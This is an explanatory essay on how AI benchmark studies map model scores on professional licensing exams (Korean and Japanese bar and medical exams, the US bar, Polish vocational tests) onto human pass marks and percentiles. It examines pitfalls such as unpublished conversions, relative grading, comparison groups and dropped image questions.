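A pass mark published as a scaled score can be almost as hard for researchers to apply as an unpublished one if they don't know how many correct answers it represents. The International Association of Privacy Professionals scores its certification examinations out of 500 and passes candidates at 300, but does not publish the conversion from correct answers. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) tested ten models on official sample papers for four of these certificates (US privacy law, privacy management, privacy technology and AI governance). They write that a score of 300 corresponds to roughly 66% to 83% of questions correct, and treat about 83% as a definite pass. They cite a preparation website for the claim that a high enough raw score guarantees a pass.

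Of the 40 results, 32 reached 83% and two fell below 66%, so the missing conversion matters for only six. Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B produced two of the six, scoring 66.7% in privacy technology and 72.7% in AI governance. Witherspoon and colleagues describe the first as barely making the minimum and the second as a likely pass. Both judgments are too confident, because the model would fail both exams if the pass mark were in the upper part of their range. Reporting such results as undecided would be more accurate, and most results would still be clear passes or fails because they lie outside the range.

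*Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 689 questions from the study guides for four American construction management certificates. The two from the American Institute of Constructors commonly use a pass mark of 70%, but the Construction Management Association of America has no fixed mark for its two because it adjusts the mark for the difficulty of each version. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless compare scores on all four with 70%.

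GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 scored above 70% on every certificate. On the two without a fixed pass mark, Claude scored 90% and 88%, so it would still pass if the mark were somewhat above 70%. GPT-4o scored 88% on the associate certificate but 78% on the professional one. It answered 39 of the professional paper's 50 questions correctly, four more than a 70% mark requires, and would fail a version with a mark of 80%.

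## Can a model pass an examination in which only the top candidates pass?

CFA Institute does not publish its raw pass marks. Under relative grading, there is no pass mark until the examiners have scored every candidate, so a model that was not one of the candidates can only be judged against a mark based on their scores.

### How a ranking produces a pass mark

The examining body ranks the candidates by total score and admits a certain number or share from the top. The score of the last person admitted is the pass mark. For example, if six candidates compete for three places each year, the pass mark is that year's third-highest score.

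| Rank | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 71 | 77 |
| 3 | 64 | 72 |
| 4 | 60 | 69 |
| 5 | 52 | 61 |
| 6 | 45 | 50 |

The pass mark is 64 in the first year and 72 in the second, so a score of 68 passes in the first year but fails in the second. The second exam may have been easier, or the second group of candidates may have been stronger. The pass mark also depends on the number of places. With only two places in the first year, it would have been 71, and a score of 68 would have failed in both years.

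Researchers could enter a model as a seventh candidate. If it scored 68 points in the first year, it would come third and the person with 64 would fail. In an examination with thousands of candidates, one more hardly changes the pass mark, so researchers can compare the model's score with the published pass mark. This is fair only if the model answered all the same questions as the candidates.

The pass mark for the Japanese bar examination can change a lot from one year to the next. The exam's first stage is a short-answer test worth 175 points, in which candidates need 40% in each of three subjects and a minimum total. According to the Japanese Ministry of Justice (法務省), the minimum total was 81 in 2025 (*令和７年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果*, 2025) and 99 in 2026 (*令和８年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果*, 2026). A candidate with 90 points who met the subject minimums would therefore have passed in 2025 and failed in 2026.

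The ministry does not describe this stage as a ranking, but its bar examination committee sets the pass mark after the test, and the mark closely followed candidates' scores. When their average rose by 16 points, from 102.1 to 118.1, the pass mark rose by 18, and the share who passed rose only from 76% to 80%.

### How many lawyers Korea admits

Only a limited number of top candidates pass the Korean bar examination. In November 2023, two months before the next examination, the South Korean Ministry of Justice (법무부) announced in *제13회 변호사시험 일시·장소 및 응시자준수사항 등 공고* (2023) that about 1,730 people would pass. It left the exact number open because that would depend on ties and the number of candidates.

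In 2026 the ministry passed 1,714 of 3,364 candidates. Its results announcement, *제15회 변호사시험 합격자 1,714명 발표 및 선택과목 개선방안 권고안 등 마련* (2026), lists the factors the examination committee considered. They include the marking results, the supply of and demand for lawyers, the number of lawyers in other major countries, and changes in Korea's population and economy. Setting the pass mark is therefore partly a decision about how many lawyers the country should have.

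The legal news site Lawfact reported the figures for three earlier years, in 로팩트 (2019), 로팩트 (2020) and 로팩트 (2021).

| Year | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Lowest passing total | Share of 1,660 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,330 | 1,691 | 50.78% | 905.55 | 54.55% |
| 2020 | 3,316 | 1,768 | 53.32% | 900.29 | 54.23% |
| 2021 | 3,156 | 1,706 | 54.06% | 895.85 | 53.97% |
| 2026 | 3,364 | 1,714 | 50.95% | 889.11 | 53.56% |

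For KMMLU-Pro, Hong and colleagues took their pass mark of 54.22% from what they call the usual cut-off, 900 points out of 1,660. This is an accurate description of the whole examination. The four cut-offs in the table are within about one percentage point of each other. On the benchmark's 150 lawyer items, they would require 81 or 82 correct answers. No model got exactly 81 right, so each model's result would be the same under all four.

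Over a longer period the pass rate has been much less stable, falling from 87.15% at the first examination to 49.35% in 2018. Kim (2020), in *9th Bar Examination*, attributes the fall to the growing number of candidates. A candidate who outscored 40% of the others would have passed comfortably in the first examination but failed in 2018.

### What multiple choice contributes to the 1,660 points

The bigger problem is that the 54.22% mark comes from an examination made up mostly of written answers. The ministry's notice for the January 2026 examination, *제15회 변호사시험 일시·장소 및 응시자준수사항 등 공고* (2025), gives the points for each paper.

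| Subject | Multiple choice | Case questions | Case-file tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public law | 100 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Criminal law | 100 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Civil law | 175 | 350 | 175 | 700 |
| Elective subject | none | 160 | none | 160 |
| Whole examination | 375 | 910 | 375 | 1,660 |

Multiple choice supplies 375 points, or 22.6% of the total. Candidates earn the other 1,285 by writing.

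원광대학교 법학전문대학원's *2026학년도 법학전문대학원 졸업시험 시행 공고* (2026) announces a law school graduation examination that copies the format of the bar examination. It lists 40 multiple-choice items in public law, 40 in criminal law and 70 in civil law, 150 in total, the same number as in KMMLU-Pro. Each subject averages 2.5 points per item. If every item carries that weight, a model's accuracy on the benchmark equals its share of the official multiple-choice points.

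Missing items and unequal weights therefore don't affect the lawyers' pass mark in KMMLU-Pro. Its weakness is that it assumes a candidate who just passes does equally well on the multiple-choice and written parts.

### Scaled scores and subject minimums

The total of 1,660 points is also unlikely to be a simple sum of raw marks. Kyung Hee University's law school, in 경희대학교 법학전문대학원's *법학전문대학원 종합시험사정지침* (2022), lets its own examiners adjust subject scores using the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. It refers them to the enforcement rule of the Bar Examination Act for this, which suggests that the bar examination makes a similar adjustment. The usual form is:

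adjusted score = target average + target spread × (raw score − average) / standard deviation

Suppose a written paper has an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, and the examiners want to rescale the scores to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. A candidate with a raw score of 40 is half a standard deviation below the average and receives 50 − 4, or 46 points. On a harder paper with an average of 35 and the same standard deviation, a raw score of 40 is half a standard deviation above the average and earns 54.

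Adjusted scores measure how well a candidate did relative to the others, so a grader could not convert a model's essay into official points without knowing how the human candidates scored. Such an adjustment would also help explain why Korea's cut-off moved by only one percentage point between 2019 and 2026, while Japan's moved by ten in a single year.

Kyung Hee's rules also fail any student who misses the minimum in a single subject, whatever their total score. The law school takes its weights from the bar examination, so the bar examination probably has subject minimums too. Hong and colleagues mention none for lawyers, and they could not have applied them properly, because three-quarters of the points in each of public, criminal and civil law come from written papers that the benchmark leaves out.

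### Is 54.22% too lenient or too strict?

The answer depends on how candidates at the cut-off divide their points between the two formats. If m is their score on multiple choice and w their score in writing, both as fractions, a total of 900 requires:

375m + 1,285w = 900

Written answers carry 3.4 times the weight of multiple choice, so a candidate who scores one percentage point lower on them needs 3.4 percentage points more on multiple choice to reach the same total.

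| Score on written papers | Multiple-choice score needed for 900 | Correct items out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 48.1% | 73 |
| 54.2% | 54.2% | 82 |
| 52% | 61.8% | 93 |
| 50% | 68.7% | 103 |
| 48% | 75.5% | 114 |

The mark of 54.22% is correct only in the second row. If candidates at the cut-off have a slightly lower writing average of 50%, the equivalent multiple-choice mark is almost 69%. If they average 56% in writing, it is 48%, and the benchmark is too strict.

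Official averages for the Korean multiple-choice papers would be needed to answer the question, but the nearest available comparison is the Japanese short-answer stage, which also tests constitutional, civil and criminal law. All candidates there averaged 58% of the points in 2025 and 67% in 2026, and those who passed averaged 63% and 72%. About half of Korean candidates pass, so those at the cut-off are close to the middle of their group. If they do as well on multiple choice as the average Japanese candidate, 54.22% is too low by about 4 to 13 percentage points.

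This is only suggestive, because the two countries' papers may differ in difficulty, but it makes "too lenient" the more likely answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was the only model to pass the lawyers' examination in KMMLU-Pro, with 84 correct answers. Its pass holds only if candidates at the cut-off average at least 53.7% on the written section. If the multiple-choice pass mark were 58%, the lower of the two Japanese averages, the model would have needed 87 correct answers and failed. It also beat the pass mark by only two questions, which could be luck.

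### Ranking candidates who have already met the minimums

An examining body can combine a ranking with fixed minimum scores. It first removes everyone who misses a minimum and then admits the highest scorers among the rest. Meeting the minimums is easier than passing the examination, because a candidate can meet all of them and still rank too low.

Hong and colleagues describe only the lawyers' examination as relative. But their rule for judicial scriveners looks incomplete, because a candidate with 40% in every subject would pass. The real examination probably selects candidates mostly by ranking or some other cut-off. If the first stages of the accountants' and patent attorneys' examinations also rank the candidates who meet the minimums, the benchmark's rules for those examinations are also easier to meet than the real ones.

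Passing only the top candidates would not change any result in KMMLU-Pro for accountants or scriveners, because no model passed either examination. Claude with thinking passed the patent attorneys' examination with 74.31%, but whether that score would have earned a place depends on how many candidates the examiners admitted that year and how well those candidates scored.

### Using each year's official mark

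A benchmark that covers complete examinations can apply the pass mark that human candidates faced in the same year. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 Japanese health professions. It tested 21 models on five years of examinations for each profession, or 55 combinations of profession and year. A model passed a combination if its accuracy on that year's questions, with and without images, reached the health ministry's pass mark.

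The pass mark for clinical laboratory technologists was 60% in all five years, but the physicians' mark rose from roughly 70% to 77% between 2021 and 2024. A model that answered 74% of the questions correctly every year would have passed the physicians' examination in 2021 and failed it in 2024.

A flat mark of 60% would have been far too lenient for physicians. MedGemma 27B, an open model that Google adapted for medicine, answered 67.1% of the physician questions correctly over the five years, which is well above 60% but well below the median official mark of 73.7%.

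The table gives each model's number of passes and its combined accuracy averaged over the 11 professions. Lingshu, Hulu-Med and MedGemma are built specifically for medicine.

| Model | Passes out of 55 | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55 | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 55 | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 84.1% |
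| Qwen3.5 VL 397B | 53 | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 VL 27B | 52 | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51 | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 51 | 77.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51 | 73.8% |
| GLM-4.6V 9B | 49 | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5 VL 9B | 39 | 64.7% |
| Lingshu 32B | 28 | 61.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 12 | 56.4% |
| Hulu-Med 14B | 6 | 51.2% |
| Hulu-Med 32B | 3 | 50.2% |
| Four smaller medical models | 0 | 26.7–32.7% |

DeepSeek-R1's 55 passes are not comparable with the others. R1 cannot read images, and in every profession its accuracy in this comparison is identical to its accuracy on text-only questions, so it seems to have passed on an easier set. In dentistry, where 44% of the questions have images, its accuracy would drop from 75.6% to about 43% if every image question counted as wrong.

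Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash but passed two fewer combinations. Its two failures were most likely in dentistry, where its five-year accuracy of 68.3% was only 3.3 points above the median mark; its margin was much larger in the other professions. Dentistry was also the only profession in which Grok 4.20, Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick scored below the median mark, which was 65%.

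The physician passes reflect only part of the official standard. Xun and colleagues applied the official mark for the general section but not the separate requirement of 80% in the required section, because their data do not label which questions belong to it. The data do include each question's section letter, so a list of the required sections might be enough to restore the condition. Xun and colleagues also do not mention the limit on prohibited options.

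The comparison is also inexact because a model's accuracy covers the whole physician paper, including the required questions, while the mark it has to reach applies only to the other questions. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the triple weight of the clinical questions in the required section.

These omissions probably matter little for the strongest models. GPT-5 answered 96.3% of the physician questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 96.7%, so both would very likely reach 80% in the required section, although they could still choose too many prohibited options. Lingshu 32B, however, answered only 74.4% correctly, just above the median mark, and could fail any physician examination it had passed if the 80% requirement were applied.

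### Choosing a substitute for a rank

A past cut-off is the easiest substitute to find. It can be good enough when the mark barely changes from year to year, as with the Korean bar total, but it can be badly wrong for other examinations. Applying Japan's 2025 bar mark to the 2026 short-answer paper would have passed a model with 46% of the points when human candidates needed 57%.

Using the year's own cut-off avoids this error. The cut-off already reflects whatever the examiners did, whether they ranked the candidates or adjusted for a hard paper, so builders need not know why it moved. It is the best choice when the model has taken everything the mark covers, as in the Japanese short-answer stage, which has its own mark and subject minimums. It would be of little use for the lawyer examination in KMMLU-Pro, because the 2026 cut-off of 889.11 points covers written papers as well as multiple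 choice.

When a model has taken only part of an examination, researchers can compare its score with the candidates' scores on that part. Japan's Ministry of Justice publishes how many people got each score in the short-answer stage. Of the 3,822 people whose papers it marked in 2026, 1,236 scored 131 points or more, so a model with 131 points would have placed in the top 32%.

The figure in the ministry's table is 36.37%, because the table includes only 3,398 people, apparently those who met every subject minimum. Both percentages are correct, but a researcher has to state which group each one is based on.

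The same method would give the Korean bar examination a better multiple-choice pass mark than 54.22%. In 2026, 50.95% of candidates passed, so the equivalent pass mark would be the multiple-choice score that 50.95% of candidates reached. If that score were 65%, a model would need 98 correct answers out of 150. Researchers need the distribution of multiple-choice scores to find the actual figure. In April 2026, the Korean ministry promised to publish detailed marking statistics in May.

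A model that reached this mark would still not have passed the bar examination. Some candidates in the top half on multiple choice fail because their written answers are poor, and others pass because their writing makes up for a weak multiple-choice score. The result would show only that the model did as well on these questions as a middle-ranked candidate.

How impressive a pass is also depends on the group with which the model is compared. The dispute over GPT-4's percentile on the US bar examination centres on this point. In 2026, about 51% of all Korean candidates passed, but 70% of that year's new graduates did. The same cut-off is therefore near the 49th percentile of all candidates and the 30th percentile of new graduates.

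## What does it mean to say that a model beat 90% of candidates?

A percentile is the percentage of a particular group of candidates who scored below a given score, so it changes with the group even when the score stays the same. Suppose a model outscores 60% of first-time candidates and 90% of those retaking the examination after failing. The model is at the 67th percentile if 77% of all candidates are first-timers, but at the 78th if only 40% are. GPT-4's percentile on the US bar examination, the best-known in this field, fell by much more than those 11 points when a researcher changed the comparison group.

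### The 90th percentile

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published with the model in March 2023, put GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Examination at 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, about the 10th percentile. Many US states use this examination. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer tasks in which candidates draft legal documents from supplied material.

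The legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre tested GPT-4 on the bar exam for OpenAI. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a total score of 297, made up of 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the drafting tasks. Karen Sloan of Reuters wrote that AI could now outperform "most law school graduates" on the exam.

OpenAI gave sources for its percentiles on several other tests but none for the bar examination. The draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from a recent examination. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart came from the Illinois bar examination of February 2019.

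### Four groups, four percentiles

The choice of February matters because most February candidates have already failed the examination in July. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compared the same scores with those of four groups.

| Score out of 400 | Illinois, February | Illinois, July | First-time candidates | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 58 | 37 | 31 | 0 |
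| 280 | 73 | 48 | 41 | 15 |
| 290 | 85 | 59 | 53 | 31 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 330 | 99 | 96 | 88 | 83 |
| 360 | 99+ | 99+ | 98 | 97 |

All four columns are approximations. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the examination, does not publish percentiles for the total score. The Illinois charts describe a similar examination that the state used until the Uniform Bar Examination replaced it in July 2019.

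In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeaters. The median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart and 282 on the July 2018 chart. GPT-4's 298 points put it at about the 68th percentile on the July chart. July candidates also include repeaters, who make up about 23% of the national total and score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half, according to an estimate cited by Martínez.

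No chart exists for first-time candidates alone, so he constructed a distribution. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to roughly the same average and spread, so he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He then assumed that the totals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

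standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve that has the failing share of candidates below it. If 27% of first-timers failed at New York's pass mark of 266, for example, z would be −0.61 and the standard deviation about 35 points, a value that closely reproduces his table. GPT-4's score is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

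This estimate does not depend much on the standard deviation, since a value of 30 would give the 64th percentile and 40 would give the 60th. The curve is less reliable for high scores. It puts 12% of first-timers at 330 or above, which would be at least 9% of all July candidates, but the Illinois chart shows only 4% in that range.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. Of every 100 first-time takers, 69 therefore remain, and GPT-4 beats 31 of them, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his table lists that figure for a score of 300.

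The right comparison group depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-time candidates or, for a comparison with actual lawyers, those who passed. First-timers are the better default, because licensing examinations are not designed to rank people who have passed. The February group is also a legitimate comparison, but calling it "test takers" was misleading.

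### Multiple choice and writing

GPT-4's overall percentile combines a strong multiple-choice result with a much weaker written one. Martínez used 158 points for the multiple-choice part, one more than Katz and colleagues, and 140 for the written part.

| Comparison group | Total | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
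| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last row he removed all scores below 135 on each half, which assumes that everyone who scored below 135 on either half failed the examination. He calls this assumption implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out. The 15th percentile is therefore the least certain figure in the table.

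He also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got an average accuracy of 75.6%, almost the same as the original 75.7%. The prompt had a large effect, however. Accuracy was 70.9% when the prompt only asked for an answer and 79.5% when it included worked examples, which correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. This gap of 23 percentile points is almost as large as the 26 points between GPT-4's multiple-choice rank among February candidates and its rank among people who passed, so a reported percentile is incomplete without the prompt used.

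The written score was harder to check. Two members of the original team, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on a mark out of six for each answer by comparing it with "representative good answers" released by state examiners. Martínez objects that nobody knows what marks the released answers received, and that the two graders had neither the official marking guide nor training in bar grading. Official graders first mark 30 anonymous sample essays to make sure they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues did send samples to other lawyers, whose marks were at least as high, but apparently those lawyers had no official guide either.

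The conversion to points is another reason for doubt. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, and its 84 and 56 points are exactly 70% of the 120 and 80 available. In a real examination, those points would be scaled and so depend on other candidates' marks. Katz and colleagues also gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, after finding that this produced more detailed answers.

Small errors in marking can change the percentile a great deal, because many candidates score close to the average. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer for its writing, it would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half of the exam.

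### The reply, and the pass

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism, telling Reuters in May 2023 that the 90th percentile was a conservative estimate. They said they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point answers the objection about repeat candidates in the February exam. Both sides agreed that without published score distributions, it is difficult to convert any score to a percentile.

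The dispute over GPT-4's rank casts little doubt on its pass. State pass marks range from 260 to 273, so its score of 297 is 24 points above the highest. Its score on the written half could drop from 140 points to 116, lowering its average mark from 4.2 to about 3.5, and it would still pass everywhere. Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

But GPT-4 did need respectable written answers to pass. The same graders gave ChatGPT's written answers 97 points. With that written score, GPT-4 would have scored 254 overall and failed in every state that uses the examination.

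The original percentile is still cited despite the dispute over it. In July 2026, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* placed the bar result "near the 90th percentile of human candidates" without specifying which candidates.

### Polish pass rates

Examining bodies often publish only the share of candidates who passed. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) compares these pass rates with language models' scores. The benchmark has almost 19,000 multiple-choice questions from Polish school and vocational examinations. The table shows averages for the vocational examinations from 2015 to 2023.

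| Field | Best model's accuracy | Candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and forestry | 58.84% | 91.85% |
| Arts | 76.70% | 82.77% |
| Mechanics, mining and metallurgy | 55.70% | 72.94% |

The model column gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly, while the human column gives the share of people who scored at least 50%. The best model's figure in agriculture and forestry is 33 points below the human figure, but this doesn't show that the model did worse than people. Its average would be a pass by the same 50% standard.

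A pass rate gives a percentile only for a score exactly at the pass mark. Suppose all the candidates sat one examination, in which 92% reached the pass mark of 50% and the model scored 59%. If everyone who passed scored between 50% and 55%, the model beat every candidate. If they all scored above 80%, it beat only the 8% who failed.

Year-to-year changes are just as hard to interpret. In mechanics, mining and metallurgy, the pass rate rose from 44% in 2015 to 100% in 2022, while the average accuracy of four models rose only from 45% to 50%. Candidates may have become better prepared, or another part of the examination may have become easier. Jassem and colleagues acknowledge that the human results include open questions, which the models did not answer. They suggest that examiners could use models to check the difficulty of new papers, but the evidence for vocational examinations is weak,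 because the models' scores rose and fell with the pass rate in mechanics but not in agriculture and forestry.

### Ranking newer models

Spain's MIR examination, which ranks physicians for specialist training posts rather than licensing them, allows a closer comparison because the press publishes scores and ranks for the people who enter each specialty. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to estimate where four open models would have ranked. The score is the number of correct answers minus a third of the number of wrong ones.

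Google's MedGemma 27B scored 130.7 on the 2023 examination, for an estimated rank of 3,029. Gemma 3 27B, the general model from which Google developed it, got the same score on the 2024 examination and ranked an estimated 626th. Part of that gap may come from the data used to estimate the ranks. For 2023 the team had the scores of the average entrant and the last entrant to most specialties, but for 2024 they had only the averages, and they call the 2024 ranks optimistic. They also had to assume a typical academic record, which counts for 10% of a candidate's total. Even with the fuller 2023 data, MedGemma's rank could plausibly be anywhere from 1,198 to 5,226. The team did not test larger models.

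Strong models can still get very different scores on written examinations. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares eight models with 42 students on essays from the Thai bar examination. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best student, but five of the eight models scored at or below the student median of 11.5. The comparison is coarse because each student accounts for 2.4 percentile points.

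The best models now score too high on multiple-choice papers for percentiles to be useful. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of the questions correctly on the Japanese physician examination. They scored around 290 out of 300 in the general section, where the 2025 pass mark was 221. The government does not publish the candidates' average, but a preparation school put it at about 230.

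With a full distribution of scores, all four models would probably be above the 99th percentile, where percentiles make them hard to tell apart. On the Illinois chart for July, ten more points move a candidate from the 59th to the 70th percentile at a score of 290, but make no visible difference at 350. Error rates are more informative at that level. Grok-4 got 4.4% of the Japanese questions wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 2.8% wrong, so Grok-4 made over 50% more errors.

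## What changes when questions with images are dropped?

Some questions in licensing examinations refer to X-rays, charts, photographs or chemical structures. Researchers who test models on text alone must decide what to do with these questions.

### Four ways to handle an image

When an exam question includes an image, a benchmark builder can drop the question, describe the image in words, keep the question without the image, or show the image to the model.

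Dropping questions with images is the simplest choice, and it avoids testing a text-only model on questions it cannot properly answer. But the official pass mark applies to the whole exam, including the dropped questions.

A written description can replace a table or a simple graph with little loss, but scans are harder to replace. One question in the 2021 Japanese physician examination shows a chest CT scan and asks which part of the heart looks abnormal. The answer is the right ventricle, which is enlarged. Mentioning the enlargement in a description would give away the answer, but without that detail the model would have to guess.

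KMMLU-Pro combines these two methods, but only for the exam papers that Hong and colleagues converted from PDF files. They took three other sets, including the physicians' set, from KorMedMCQA. Those sets never had image questions because KorMedMCQA covers only text.

Kasai and colleagues used the third method in IgakuQA, their collection of Japanese physician licensing exams. About a quarter of its questions refer to images, and the models received only the text. This puts a model at a disadvantage, but the number of available points stays the same, so the official pass mark still applies. GPT-4 earned its six passes without seeing the images.

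*KorMedMCQA-V* and the Japanese benchmark JMed48k use the fourth method and show the images to models that can process them. Xun and colleagues could not include a few images in JMed48k because the health ministry does not release them, mostly for privacy reasons. The missing images affect only a handful of the questions they scored.

### How many questions go missing

*KorMedMCQA-V* combines its image questions with the text questions in KorMedMCQA to form mixed papers of the Korean physician examination for 2022 and 2023. The 2022 paper has 134 text questions and 147 with images, and the 2023 paper has 150 and 157. Dropping the image questions therefore removes slightly more than half of each paper.

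KMMLU-Pro's physician set also has 150 questions, and they are probably the same 150. Both sets come from KorMedMCQA, and the number of text questions matches the 2023 examination but not the 2022 one. However, Hong and colleagues say only that they used the latest examinations, without giving the year, and a later examination could have left the same number of text questions.

For the other licences, the KMMLU-Pro paper reports how many questions were kept but not how many each exam contained. Leaving aside the lawyers' examination, KMMLU-Pro has eight exams in law, tax, accounting and valuation. For six of them, the number of questions kept is a multiple of 40 or up to four below one, as one would expect if each subject had 40 questions and the team removed a few.

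The table lists the estimated original lengths of seven papers under that assumption. The lawyers' figure comes from the law school examination that copies the bar format, and the physicians' figure comes from the 2023 mixed paper.

| Licence | Items kept | Items set (estimate) | Items missing (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Damage adjuster | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Public labour attorney | 239 | 240 | 1 |
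| Customs broker | 159 | 160 | 1 |
| Judicial scrivener | 198 | 200 | 2 |
| Tax accountant | 238 | 240 | 2 |
| Appraiser | 196 | 200 | 4 |
| Patent attorney | 109 | 120 | 11 |
| Physician | 150 | at least 307 | at least 157 |
| Public accountant | 208 | unknown | unknown |
| Doctor of Korean medicine | 288 | unknown | unknown |
| Dentist | 252 | unknown | unknown |
| Pharmacist | 271 | unknown | unknown |
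| Herb pharmacist | 244 | unknown | unknown |

The team also discarded questions with more than one accepted answer, so images do not explain every missing question. *KorMedMCQA-V* reports that fewer than 5% of the questions for dentists and pharmacists had images. If so, images would account for at most 13 or 14 missing questions in each set.

Dropping the questions with images leaves the law and tax papers nearly complete, with the possible exception of the patent attorneys' paper. The physicians' paper is the least complete of those with an estimate, and several models got their best scores on it, including o1 with 96.67%.

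### What a score on part of a paper can prove

Suppose a paper has N questions. A model answers m of them and gets c right. Its score on the full paper must lie between two limits:

lowest possible score = c / N

highest possible score = (c + N − m) / N

The lower limit on a model's score for the full exam assumes that it would get every untested question wrong, and the upper limit assumes that it would get them all right. A model that scores 90% on the 150 text questions from 2023 has 135 correct answers, so its score on all 307 questions could be anywhere from 44% (135/307) to 95% (292/307). The gap between the limits always equals the untested share of the exam, which is 51 percentage points here. For the customs brokers' exam, with one question missing out of 160, it would be 0.6 points.

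The Korean physician examination requires 60% overall, which is 185 correct answers out of 307. Answering all 150 text questions correctly would give a score of only 49%, so a model could not pass on those questions alone.

The limits are wide because they allow for absurd results, such as getting all 157 image questions wrong. The model with 135 correct answers needs 50 more to reach 60%, or 32% of the image questions. Guessing among five options would get it about 31, so it would need to do moderately better than guessing. If KMMLU-Pro's physician set is the one from 2023, o1 had 145 correct answers and would need only 40 more. A high text score therefore makes an overall score of 60% likely only under an assumption about how well the model reads images. It also doesn't show whether the model would meet the minimum for each session, which it could miss in a session where the image questions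 are concentrated.

### The Korean physician papers with their images

Some models have been tested on questions with the images included, so their scores on these questions don't have to be assumed. *KorMedMCQA-V*, published in February 2026, has 1,534 image questions from the Korean physician examinations of 2012 to 2023. About 30% of them have more than one image. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 96.9% correctly and GPT-5 answered 93.9%. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, reached 83.7%, while the best model built specifically for Korean reached 43.2%. Always choosing the most common answer letter would score 22.4%.

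Questions with several images were harder. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell from 97.7% with one image to 87.2% with three or more, although only 39 questions had that many. The average over all 51 models fell from 57.0% to 50.3%.

These scores do not show how often a model needed the image. In one sample question, a 67-year-old man has a sudden, severe headache, a stiff neck and vomiting, and the candidate must make a diagnosis from a brain scan. One of the options is subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The symptoms alone point towards it, so a model could choose it without looking at the scan.

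The mixed papers show what dropping the images would have done to the overall score.

| Model and year | Text questions | Image questions | Whole mixed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 2023 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Lingshu 32B, 2023 | 64.4% | 71.3% | 68.0% |
| MedGemma 27B, 2022 | 64.4% | 52.3% | 58.1% |
| MedGemma 27B, 2023 | 61.3% | 57.7% | 59.5% |
| Average of 51 models, 2022 | 59.0% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
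| Average of 51 models, 2023 | 59.5% | 57.7% | 58.6% |

On average the text questions were only slightly easier, so dropping the image questions, which made up half the paper, changed the score by one or two points. Gemini would have passed comfortably either way. In both years MedGemma 27B scored above 60% on the text questions but below 60% on the full paper, so it would have passed a text-only benchmark despite failing the full paper. In 2023 Lingshu 32B did better on questions with images than on those without, so dropping image questions can also lower a model's score.

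The mixed papers also leave out questions that the examining body did not release, and "R-type" questions, in which candidates choose a stated number of correct answers from eight to ten options. The builders therefore applied the official minimums as percentages of the remaining questions. A model needed 60% overall and 40% in each of three parts: questions 1 to 20 of the first session, the rest of that session, and the other sessions combined. Of the 51 models, 15 passed the 2022 exam and 20 passed the 2023 exam. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 68.4% overall on the 2022 exam but failed because it averaged 38.3% on the first 20 questions.

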